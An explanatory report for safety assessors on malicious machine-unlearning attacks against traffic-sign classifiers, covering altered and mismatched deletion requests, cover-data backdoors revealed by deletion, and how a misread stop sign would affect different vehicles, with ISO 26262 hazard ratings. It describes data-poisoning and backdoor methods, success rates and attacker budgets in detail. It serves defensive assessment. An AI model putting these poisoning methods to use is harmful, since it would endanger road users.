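The attacker could also influence which wrong label the model gave to airplanes. The model had previously classified 878 airplane pictures correctly. After a request with 2,000 altered copies aimed at "cat", it labelled 378 of them as cats and another 214 as ships. It labelled 5 as cats after an honest deletion, and only 25 after a request with 400 altered copies. Ruining the model's accuracy on a class therefore took far fewer altered copies than controlling which wrong label it gave.

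The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are closer to what a sign classifier would face. Altering half of the apple pictures lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with honest deletion. When Hu and colleagues designed the changes to make the model mistake apples for sweet peppers, it recognized only 2 of the 71 apple pictures it had previously got right, compared with 54 after an honest deletion. It labelled 41 of the 71 as sweet peppers. Confusing an apple with a sweet pepper is plausibly similar to confusing two round speed-limit signs. A stop sign has a shape and colour pattern that few other signs share, so it may be harder to make a model mistake it for another sign.

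The damage depends on how the images are altered and on the model's architecture. Hu and colleagues also tried simply blending a faint picture from one class into a picture from another. In CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 points but barely changed accuracy on three other classes. It had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100 or on a third collection. With 400 altered copies, overall accuracy fell by 5.7 points on one type of network and by 2.5 points or less on another.

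### Deleting data that the model never saw

*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, examines what happens when a company never checks that the submitted data were in the training set. The attacker, who wanted the model to fail on everything, submitted requests containing 10 to 100 images, and the company removed them by gradient ascent.

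When the attacker had full access to the model, accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Ten images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 80 percentage points, but their effect on ImageNet varied widely, and the attack became consistent there only with 50 or more. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

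The evidence is less clear for an attacker without access to the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues report 8.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their abstract, but the largest drop on test images in their results table is 38 percentage points. That would leave accuracy at around 50%, which is still low enough to ruin a classifier. This attacker could also measure how well the model would perform after each trial request, which a stranger writing to a carmaker could not do.

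An attacker doesn't need to have contributed any training data. Requests to delete ten images that started as random pixels cut the model's accuracy on the remaining training data by 67 points, and requests to delete ten from an unrelated collection cut it by 31. Huang and colleagues expect that simple checks would catch these foreign images. Requesting the deletion of more images doesn't always do more harm. Ten images prepared on a substitute model lowered the real model's accuracy by 48 points on average, while a hundred lowered it by less than 4, so a limit on the size of each request would not stop this attack.

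Huang and colleagues tested only gradient ascent, an especially fragile method, and two variants of it. The variants try to preserve performance on the remaining data, yet the maximum drop was still around 90 points. The results don't carry over to full retraining, where a request to delete an image that isn't in the training set removes nothing. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the practical risk low because few companies had deployed unlearning.

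An honest requester can cause some of the same damage. *Confess What You Know* (September 2026) examined language models that were asked to forget information they had never memorized. Gradient ascent on this unseen data erased almost nothing and accounted for most of the damage to the model's other abilities. A driver who sends a new photograph of a sign instead of the original recording might have a similar effect on an image classifier. An assessor should therefore treat mismatched requests as a source of accidental faults as well as attacks.

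### Targeted errors and general collapse

A sign classifier with 3.6% overall accuracy would fail any test before release. The attack would mainly waste the company's computing time and delay a legitimate update. It would endanger road users only if the company sent updates to cars without testing them.

Targeted errors are more dangerous on the road because the rest of the model can keep working. One version of Huang and colleagues' attack damaged accuracy on a chosen class while the others lost less than 10 points. A test that reports accuracy for each class would catch both this and the loss of the airplane class that Hu and colleagues caused. It might not catch an attack like Qian and colleagues', which targets particular images. If an attacker made the classifier misread the stop sign at one junction, it could still classify all 270 stop images in GTSRB correctly.

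However, a stronger attack is easier to notice because it lowers the model's accuracy more. Qian and colleagues also tested the attack on a small collection of dog and fish pictures. Altering 4% of the training pictures gave a 65% success rate and left the updated model with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Altering 8% raised the success rate to 97.5% but reduced accuracy to 77.2%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to accept a lower chance of success.

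Accuracy tests can also miss a change in the model's confidence. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes malicious requests that distort a model's estimate of its own uncertainty while preserving the labels it predicts. For example, a stop sign that used to score 0.90 might score 0.45 and still be classified as "stop". The test would count it as correct, but vehicle software that ignores signs scoring below 0.50 would discard it. Engineers should compare both confidence scores and labels before and after an update.

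### Later attacks with accurate requests

All the mismatched requests above are vulnerable to detection because the submitted data don't match the company's records. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, point out that comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, would expose the altered copies. The attacker in their own study avoids this by making a matched request, contributing harmless-looking images before training and later requesting the deletion of exactly those images. The images condense information from many others, so the model comes to rely on them. Deleting these images, which made up at most 1% of the training set, cut accuracy by up to 50%.

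*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who also plants data before training, but can wait until after training to choose the target.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on language models that requires neither altered copies nor planted data. A language model can store facts about two unrelated names in overlapping parts of its parameters. The attacker damages what the model knows about one name by asking the company to remove the other, which the company is willing to do. The company carries out the request correctly, and its check passes because it covers only the name in the request. Ordinary users can cause the same damage by accident. Li and colleagues did not test image classifiers, but the equivalent for traffic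 signs would be a set of genuine "no entry" images whose deletion makes the model worse at recognizing stop signs.

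## Assess deletions of genuine records that still cause harm

A matched request lists genuine, unaltered training records. Checking it against the company's files will therefore reveal no discrepancy, and retraining without the records is the correct response. The updated model can still be dangerous if the requester chose those records for how their removal would change the model's behavior.

Most attacks of this kind depend on cover data (also called camouflage or mitigation samples), which are training examples that suppress a backdoor until they are deleted. The attacker contributes them along with the images that create the backdoor, waits for the company to train and test its model, and then asks the company to delete only the cover data.

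### How cover data hide a backdoor

Suppose an attacker contributes 20 photographs of stop signs that all carry the same small sticker. Five of them, the planted images, are wrongly labeled "speed limit 80". The other 15, the cover images, are correctly labeled "stop". The network trains on all 20 along with thousands of ordinary pictures.

A car then passes a stop sign with that sticker. Imagine that the training images vote for or against "speed limit 80", and that the network gives this answer if the total is above zero. The ordinary images contribute −2, because the sign still looks like a stop sign. The five planted images contribute +1 each, and the fifteen cover images −0.4 each:

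total = −2 + (5 × 1) − (15 × 0.4) = −3

The network therefore answers "stop", and a test with the sticker would find no fault. Each deletion of a cover image then raises the total by 0.4:

| Cover images deleted | Total for "speed limit 80" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | stop |
| 7 | −0.2 | stop |
| 8 | +0.2 | speed limit 80 |
| 15 | +3.0 | speed limit 80 |

Stop signs without the sticker are unaffected throughout. The planted and cover images count toward the total only when the sticker is present, so the total for a sign without it stays at −2.

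Every image the company deletes in this example is a clear, correctly labelled photograph of a stop sign. The five harmful images stay in the training set. Deleting all 20 of the contributor's images would return the total for a marked sign to −2 and remove the backdoor. It therefore helps to check everything a requester has contributed as well as the images named in the request.

Real networks don't add up votes this neatly, and the numbers are invented. But the example helps explain why attack success rises slowly, then steeply, in the experiments below. The first seven deletions change no answers. The network also recognizes some signs more firmly than others. If the ordinary images contributed −4 for a sharp, well-lit stop sign, the network's answer would change only at the thirteenth deletion.

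Cover data could also arise by accident. A few mislabelled pictures of snow-covered stop signs might do no harm while many correctly labelled ones outweigh them. If the driver who supplied most of the correct ones had them deleted, the mislabelled ones could start to cause errors. None of the experiments below tested this.

### From Hidden Poison to traffic signs

Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hidden Poison*, a 2022 workshop paper that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference published in 2023. Their attack used no trigger and made the model misclassify one chosen picture after the company deleted the cover data. The attacker needed full access to the model to prepare the images. In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) consider this requirement impractical where companies keep their models secret.

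Later attackers needed less information. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) combines cover data with a backdoor. Its attacker knows nothing about the model and sees none of the other training data. In *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024), the attacker prepares more effective cover images on a substitute model, using similar public data. The attacker in *ReVeil* needs neither a substitute model nor extra data. All three teams tested their attacks on GTSRB.

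### Results on the German benchmark

Zhang and colleagues added 300 planted and 600 cover images to 34,799 ordinary GTSRB training images. They then deleted the cover images in ten equal batches and retrained the network from scratch after each batch. The attack success rate was 5.09% at the start, 22.07% after five batches, 45.50% after eight and 78.03% after all ten. Clean accuracy stayed between 96.07% and 96.41%, compared with 96.48% for a network trained without the attacker's images, so an engineer who measured only clean accuracy would have had no reason to reject any of the ten updates.

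A second version of the attack targeted a single picture and needed no mark. Zhang and colleagues used 5 planted and 15 cover images, and deleting the cover images raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. One person could easily supply 20 images, but the researchers measured success only on the picture itself and 50 near-copies of it. A vehicle's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, and a network that misreads one frame may read the next correctly.

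Alam and colleagues tested four kinds of mark on GTSRB, each meant to make the model misread signs as "speed limit 20". The average success rate was 97.56% without cover images and 6.62% with them. Removing the cover images through exact unlearning raised it to 96.48%, so the deletion restored almost the whole backdoor. However, the attacker supplied a very large amount of data, between 6 and 60 images for every 100 others. On the full GTSRB training set, the upper figure would mean more than 23,000 images.

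Huang, Mao and Zhong achieved a similar result with far fewer images. In one test, the attacker supplied 314 planted and 99 cover images, about 1% of the training set. Full retraining without the cover images raised the attack's success rate from about 20% to 99.89%. Before the retraining, the backdoor was less well hidden than in the other two studies, but a tester would have needed to know the mark to measure it.

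The three studies compare as follows. The third column counts planted and cover images together.

| Attack on GTSRB | Labels on the planted images | Attacker's images per 100 others | Success before deletion | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, any marked sign | wrong | 2.6 | 5.09% | 78.03% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one picture | wrong | 0.06 | 0% | 100% |
| Alam and colleagues, average of four marks | wrong | 6 to 60 | 6.62% | 96.48% |
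| Huang, Mao and Zhong, first mark | wrong | 1 | 22.15% | 99.89% |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong, second mark | wrong | 3 | 20.59% | 96.35% |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong, third mark | correct | 1 | 2.79% | 79.04% |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong, fourth mark | correct | 1 | 0.02% | 5.15% |

Huang, Mao and Zhong also reran Zhang and colleagues' attack with their own network and fewer images. The success rate rose from 28.44% to 99.63%. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on one team's code or network, although how well the backdoor stays hidden varies with the amount and quality of the cover data.

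### Why a faithful deletion helps the attacker

Full retraining defeats altered copies when a company deletes the images outright, but it doesn't protect against cover data, because it removes the cover images' influence completely and leaves the planted images in place. Approximate methods remove less of that influence. When Huang, Mao and Zhong deleted the cover images with Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update, the attack's success rate on GTSRB reached 80.20%, compared with 99.89% after retraining. Clean accuracy also fell from 98.3% to 95.2%, which a tester could notice. Training on separate shards makes the attack harder, because the attacker must supply more images.

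The attack also works without a special unlearning procedure. If a carmaker leaves the erased cover images out of its next training run, it produces the same backdoored model.

Ordinary deletion requests can weaken the attack if the company uses an approximate update. In Huang, Mao and Zhong's CIFAR-10 experiments with the first-order update, the attack's success rate was 83.6% when only the 200 cover images were deleted, but 19.7% when they were deleted in a batch of 5,000 images, most of them ordinary. The larger deletion also lowered clean accuracy to 84.5%. Retraining doesn't dilute the attack this way, because a few thousand other deletions would leave most of the ordinary data and all of the planted images in the training set.

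Splitting the cover images into small batches made the approximate update erratic. After four successive deletions of 50 images, the attack's success rates were 51%, 17%, 24% and 77%. A team that tested the model after the second or third batch could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Many companies keep training a model on new data, which weakens a backdoor. In another CIFAR-10 experiment by Huang, Mao and Zhong, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after about 20 passes over new, clean data. When they deleted cover images at that point, the success rate rose to a new peak and took about 80 passes to fall below 50% again. An attacker could use a deletion request to revive a backdoor that regular training had weakened.

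### What the averages imply for stop signs

None of the three studies reports a separate result for stop signs. Their success rates are averages over marked pictures of many sign types, and only 270 of the 12,630 test images show stop signs. But a high enough average success rate limits how many stop signs the network could still have read correctly.

A success rate of 99.89% on the whole test set would mean the attack failed on about 14 marked images. Even if all 14 were stop signs, the network would have misread the other 256 of the 270 stop signs, or 95%. This assumes that Huang, Mao and Zhong followed the usual procedure of marking every test image outside the target class, and that "stop" was not the target. Their detection tests used the benchmark's sixth class as the target, which is not the stop-sign class.

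The other averages are too low for this argument. Alam and colleagues' average of 96.48% would leave about 440 images unaffected, more than the 270 stop signs in the test set. Nothing in particular suggests that the attack failed on stop signs, but the published average doesn't rule it out. An assessor concerned with stop signs should ask for the success rate on those images alone.

### Whether the attacker controls the labels

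In most of the GTSRB experiments, the planted images have wrong labels. This is realistic for a volunteer dataset that accepts contributors' own labels, or for a supplier that delivers labeled images. It's much less realistic for video from customers' cars, because the carmaker's staff or contractors label the images. They would label a stop sign that has a sticker on it as "stop", so the planted image would become another cover image.

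An attacker can get around this by planting images with correct labels. For example, the attacker could supply pictures of real speed-limit signs that carry the mark. The labeller would correctly label them, and the network may learn to associate the mark with the speed-limit label. The cover images are then marked pictures of other sign types, also with correct labels.

The last two rows of the table show this version's results on GTSRB. With the first mark, the success rate rose from 2.79% to 79.04% after retraining. With the second it reached only 5.15%, and Huang, Mao and Zhong say that this type of backdoor doesn't work properly on GTSRB. Retraining with SISA gave similar results. The first mark's success rate was 72.30% with three shards and 69.58% with five, while the second's stayed below 5%. For the first mark, the attacker supplied roughly 370 planted images and 40 cover images.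 This attack is the closest to a carmaker's situation, because neither the labels nor the deletion request would look wrong, but all the evidence for it comes from one team, and a similar attack failed.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes UNCLEAN, an attack that uses no cover images. The researchers added a faint mark to correctly labelled images from several classes, so that the model learned only a weak link between the mark and the target class. The attacker then requested the deletion of ordinary, unmarked images from the other classes. This weakened what the model had learned about those classes, making it more likely to assign marked images to the target class. Arazzi and colleagues argue that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose deletion requests contain only clean data. They tested UNCLEAN on images of digits, clothing and everyday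 objects, but not on traffic signs.

In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (July 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues question how realistic those requests were, because UNCLEAN's deletions were not limited to records that the attacker had supplied. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, deleting only records that had been used in training. The success rate rose from 15.78% to 76.73% with SISA, but only from 21.28% to 39.45% with the first-order update. The attack can therefore work with genuine training records, but its strength depends heavily on the deletion method.

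In Zhao, Li and colleagues' own attack, every image is correctly labeled, and attackers can delete only images they supplied. The planted and cover images together totaled 2,000, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With SISA, deleting 250 of the 1,500 cover images raised the attack's success rate from 8.91% to 89.01%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker had to delete most of the cover data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate of Zhao, Li and colleagues' attack rose from 10.67% to 80.30%.

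The first-order update gave a similar success rate on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 93.35% to 83.24%. Deleting the same number of ordinary images lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from the update method. An ordinary accuracy test would have detected this drop but wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

Zhao, Li and colleagues didn't test their attack on traffic signs. On GTSRB, 4% of the training set would be about 1,570 images, equivalent to all the images of 52 physical signs. The attacker prepares the images on a substitute model, using similar data. The attack still worked when the substitute differed in architecture from the real model, so keeping the architecture secret would be a weak defence.

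### Deleting genuine records when nothing was planted

An attacker might be able to do harm without adding anything to the training data. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 conference paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all unaltered. The attacker calculated which of these images to delete and which faint mark would fool the model afterwards.

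An attacker with 10% of the data had 2% to 3% of the training set deleted. The mark then succeeded 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the approximate unlearning method. When the attacker had 50% of the data, the mark succeeded 81% to 92% of the time. Random deletions gave a success rate of about 2%, but Liu, Wang and colleagues also used a random mark in that comparison. A carefully calculated mark can sometimes fool an unaltered model, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the deletions.

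Their second attack provides a better comparison. The attacker planted correctly labelled, marked images, which made up 1% of the training set. Before any deletion, the mark succeeded 37.4% of the time. An attacker with half the training data then chose 3.9% of the training set for deletion, which raised the success rate to 86.3%. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of images at random, the rate was only 26.7%. The mark was the same in both cases, so the choice of images made the difference. But clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.4%, which a release test should catch.

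These attackers hold far more data than a car owner could. Even 10% of the GTSRB training set is about 3,900 images, or all the images of 130 physical signs. A company that supplies training data could have that much. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the version of the attack with nothing planted only on approximate updates, not on retraining, so their results don't show that deleting a few percent of ordinary sign images from a training set creates a backdoor in a retrained model.

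Deleting genuine images can also make a model easier to fool with altered pictures. Engineers sometimes train a network on slightly altered pictures so that it learns to resist them. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, attacked models trained this way. They chose test pictures that a model still classified correctly after alteration. For each one, they deleted training images that the model represented similarly, favouring those whose deletion would help push the model towards a wrong answer.

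After 100 deletions chosen by AdvUA for each target picture, alterations of the same strength as before succeeded about 88% of the time on CIFAR-10. Random deletions had much less effect. AdvUA also worked with SISA, where 50 deletions gave a success rate of about 66% for one type of alteration. For a sign classifier, the equivalent would be a deletion request that names only ordinary photographs of signs but causes the network to misread a stop sign with a few stickers, which it used to read correctly.

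However, Zhao, Qian and colleagues gave their attacker unusual freedom. The attacker could have any training image deleted, including other people's, and knew the model's parameters in the main tests. The attack also needs a hundred images for a single target picture, which is more than GTSRB holds of any three physical signs. The alterations were small changes to digital pixels, which are easier to control than stickers on a road sign.

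Honest deletion requests might cause some of the same damage. When Zhao, Qian and colleagues used the first-order update to delete a random 2% to 10% of the training images, the protected models became less resistant to altered pictures. A carmaker that relies on this kind of protection should therefore measure it again after large deletions, even if nobody suspects an attack.

### How many images an attacker would need

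The number of images an attacker has to supply determines who could carry out these attacks. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training set, a carmaker with a million images is fairly safe from individuals, because the 2.6 images per 100 in Zhang and colleagues' main attack would mean supplying about 26,000.

But the number of images an attacker needs may grow more slowly than the training set. Zhang and colleagues also trained nine sub-models on separate ninths of the GTSRB data. The attacker needed 4,300 images in total, or about 480 per sub-model, compared with 900 for one network trained on all the data. Cutting the training data to a ninth therefore only about halved the number of attacker images needed per model. If the same pattern held at larger scales, attacking a model trained on a million images would take a few thousand attacker images. This is a rough extrapolation from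 one small benchmark, and results may differ for carmakers' training sets. Even so, an assessor shouldn't treat a large training set as sufficient protection.

The attacker also has to get those images selected for training and later deleted, which is easier through a volunteer platform than through a customer's car.

*BadFU* (2025) extends the use of cover data to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only parameter changes to a central server. A malicious participant trains on both planted and cover images, then asks the server to remove the influence of the cover images. If suppliers or vehicles trained a shared sign classifier this way, the carmaker would have no images to inspect when it received either the contribution or the deletion request.

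### From marked image files to marked road signs

In all the GTSRB experiments, software altered image files that already showed a single, cropped sign, and the network then classified them. Nobody put a mark on a physical sign, photographed it from a moving car, or ran a sign detector.

A sticker on a real sign changes in apparent size, angle and brightness as the car approaches. The detector also crops the sign slightly differently in each frame, so the sticker's position within the crop shifts. Some marks that work in image files would probably fail under these conditions. Others might still work, since the altered stop signs in the earlier experiment fooled a classifier in most drive-by frames without any change to the model. None of the studies above ran a drive-by test of a cover-data backdoor.

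## Estimate what a misread sign would do to the vehicle

A wrong label changes how a car moves only if other software accepts the label and acts on it, and a driver may be watching. The same classifier fault could display a wrong number on one vehicle's dashboard and send another through a junction without stopping. An assessor therefore has to trace how the particular vehicle uses the label.

### From the camera to the brakes

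Gao, in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Delft, describes the usual modular design, which has separate software for perception, planning and control. Suppose an updated classifier in such a vehicle reads a stop sign as "speed limit 80":

1. The detector finds the sign in the camera frame. In many systems one network both finds and classifies signs, so a deletion could affect both tasks.
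2. The classifier outputs "speed limit 80" and a score.
3. The tracker matches the sign from frame to frame and combines the labels, for example by majority vote.
4. If the car has a map that records a stop sign at this junction, the software can detect the conflict. It then needs a rule for which source to trust.
5. The planner chooses a speed. The label "stop" would make it plan a halt at the line. Without that label it may keep going, though it may still brake for crossing traffic that the sensors detect.
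6. The control software carries out the plan, unless a driver intervenes.

An assessor shouldn't assume that the map comparison exists. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 brands found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera. Manuals leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence that those systems use only the camera, but a safety argument that relies on a map needs proof from the design documents. A map also can't help with a stop sign installed since the map was last updated.

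The vehicle has to recognize a stop sign early enough to stop. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. It needs about 32 metres to stop gently (braking at 3 m/s²) and about 12 metres in an emergency (8 m/s²). If the car first detects the sign from 50 metres away, it has 1.3 seconds to classify it correctly in time for a gentle stop, or 2.7 seconds for an emergency stop. At 20 frames per second, that is about 26 and 55 frames. These figures ignore delays in the software and brakes. A classifier that recognizes the sign only in the last ten metres would score well on close-up test images, but the car would still cross the stop line.

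### The same error in four kinds of vehicle

In a car that only displays signs, only the driver sees the error. Of the cars Wang and colleagues tested, the three that could read speed limits showed a new limit only when the car was about halfway past the sign. So the driver in the example would see "80" on the dashboard after passing a real stop sign in plain view. The error matters mainly if the driver has missed the sign and trusts the display. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the related point that a component engineers have rated non-critical can still cause a hazard by performing poorly.

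Driver assistance that brakes for stop signs is riskier, because a driver who has watched it stop correctly many times may wait for it to do so again. At 50 km/h, a one-second reaction time adds 14 metres to the stopping distance. To stop at the line, the driver would have to notice that the car isn't braking at least 26 metres away, only 6 metres after a gentle stop should have begun.

A driverless car has no driver to notice a misread sign, so it depends on its map, on sensors that detect other road users, and sometimes on a remote assistant. If it runs a stop sign when the crossing road is clear, it only breaks the law, but if a hedge hides an approaching cyclist, the sensors may detect the cyclist too late.

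Gao also describes end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a system may not produce a separate sign label. Without one, there is nothing to vote on or compare with a map, and no attack success rate to measure. Deleting recordings could still make the system worse at stopping, since it learned what to do at stop signs from recordings of people driving. Engineers would have to measure the car's behaviour, such as whether it stopped and how far from the line. The deletion experiments described earlier all used classifiers, so applying their results to an end-to-end system is speculative.

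### Voting over ten frames

A car sees each sign many times as it approaches, and combining those readings removes many errors. Suppose the classifier misreads 5% of frames, each independently of the others, and the tracker takes a majority vote over ten frames. The vote goes wrong if at least six frames are wrong:

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10

k is the number of wrong frames, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose those frames from the ten. The answer is about 2.8 in a million. A five–five tie is more likely, at about 61 in a million, so the rule for breaking ties matters.

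Suppose instead that the classifier reads 95% of signs correctly in every frame and misreads the other 5% in every frame, because of something it learned about them. The error rate per frame is still 5%. But the classifier misreads all ten frames of an affected sign, so the vote is also wrong for 5% of signs, about 18,000 times as often as before. A backdoor could behave this way, since the trigger stays on the sign as the vehicle approaches.

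Voting can even strengthen a fault. The table shows what happens when a marked sign has a fixed chance of fooling each frame, and the frames are otherwise independent:

| Chance of misreading each frame | Chance of a wrong majority in ten frames |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 97% |

An attack that succeeds on 80% of single images could therefore succeed on nearly every approach to the marked sign, while one that succeeds on 30% would usually fail.

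Real errors lie between these extremes. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used image sequences from the GTSRB training set, with realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other problems added. The classifier misread 7.89% of single frames. Voting cut the error to 5.57% on average over the sequence, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. If the errors had been independent, the tenth-frame figure would have been at most about 0.055%, even with every tie counted as wrong.

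Groß and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions that last through the whole approach. Dirt that covers part of a sign in one frame also covers it in the next. They also built a tool that estimates how far to trust the combined label, based partly on how many frames agree. This works for ordinary errors, but if a backdoor produced the same wrong label in all ten frames, the result would look like strong agreement.

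Running several classifiers in parallel has a similar weakness. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks and reduced severe errors on half the GTSRB test set to 11, from 17 for the best single network. But all three networks learned from the same training set, so planted images and the deletion of the cover images would affect all of them.

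### Tests on production cars

Published attacks on sign classifiers are often much less effective on a complete vehicle. Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that security analysts should check whether an attack can be reproduced and carried out in real conditions before counting it as a threat.

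Wang and colleagues ran such a check on four production cars from 2023 and 2024, and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. They prepared each attack on two publicly available models, then tested it on every sign type that each car supported, for a total of 30 combinations. Only two of the 30 (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack prepared on one model was used against another.

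Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and they occurred in all three runs. The overall success rate is therefore low, but one popular car had a serious weakness. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so the tests provide little evidence about higher speeds or bad weather.

The researchers then found a likely reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign and its location until they pass that location, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

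This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let p be the attack's chance of success in each:

- To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch, so its chance is p^m.
- To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With five stretches and p = 50%, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging over the approach would give 50% for both.

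Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) displayed images that people take for advertising or graffiti but that sign-recognition systems read as signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). The images fooled production cars from two leading brands in 97% of trials. In a driving simulator, they caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while older attacks of the same kind caused none. A false stop sign on a fast road can lead to a rear-end collision, so an assessor should also look for ordinary signs that an updated model reads as "stop".

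### Which results apply to an altered model

Both teams altered what the camera saw and did not change the cars' software. The 6.67% success rate measures how often a pattern prepared on one model also fools another, unknown model, so it doesn't apply to malicious unlearning. After a malicious deletion request, the fault is in the classifier itself, so multiplying the backdoor success rates on GTSRB by 6.67% to estimate the risk on the road would be wrong.

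The findings about the rest of the vehicle still apply, because the display timing and the memory work the same way whether a sticker or a changed model caused the wrong label. However, the formula for hiding a sign assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If a model misreads a particular stop sign from every distance, the memory never stores a correct reading and offers no protection. If the model misreads only distant signs, the car may store the correct label later, perhaps too late to stop gently.

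Neither study establishes what happens when a car reads one sign as another, which is the error in the stop-sign example. Wang and colleagues left this to future work, but explained that the outcome depends on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. For a speed-limit sign, the last reading before the sign determines the result if readings are replaced, and the first reading does if they aren't. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs together or alternately. An assessor needs the replacement rule from the manufacturer because it could determine whether a given misreading is dangerous.

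### When an ordinary update stopped cars from waiting

In a well-documented case, an update that Waymo made to its own software led to its driverless taxis failing to stop. The case did not involve an attack or misread traffic signs.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, when some cars were stopped or stopping for a school bus, their software classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

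The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 cars had a fix by 17 November. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so the fleet covered roughly 15 million miles between mid-September and the start of the repair.

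Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding people and vehicles kept working throughout, which is a reason not to equate a missed stop with a crash. But the case also shows that an existing feature can become dangerous when another part of the software changes. Updating a sign classifier could cause a similar problem if, for example, the planner relied on confidence scores that the update lowered.

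In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

In one of the later incidents, the human fallback failed, according to a preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. A misread stop sign might not even trigger a request for help, because the classifier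 could give the wrong sign a high score, such as 0.95 for "speed limit 80".

### How engineers rate a missed stop sign

The car industry rates hazards with a method from ISO 26262, its standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software. Engineers give each hazardous event three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in the situation where the fault would matter.
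- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. A higher number means that the driver or others involved are less able to prevent harm.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for combining the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, which is to add them up. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest of the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero in any category, gives no level.

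Here is how an engineer might rate a missed stop sign at 50 km/h where there is regular crossing traffic. The scores are illustrative and don't come from a manufacturer:

| Vehicle | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | S3 | E4 | C0 | no level |
| Supervised braking assistance | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Driverless car | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

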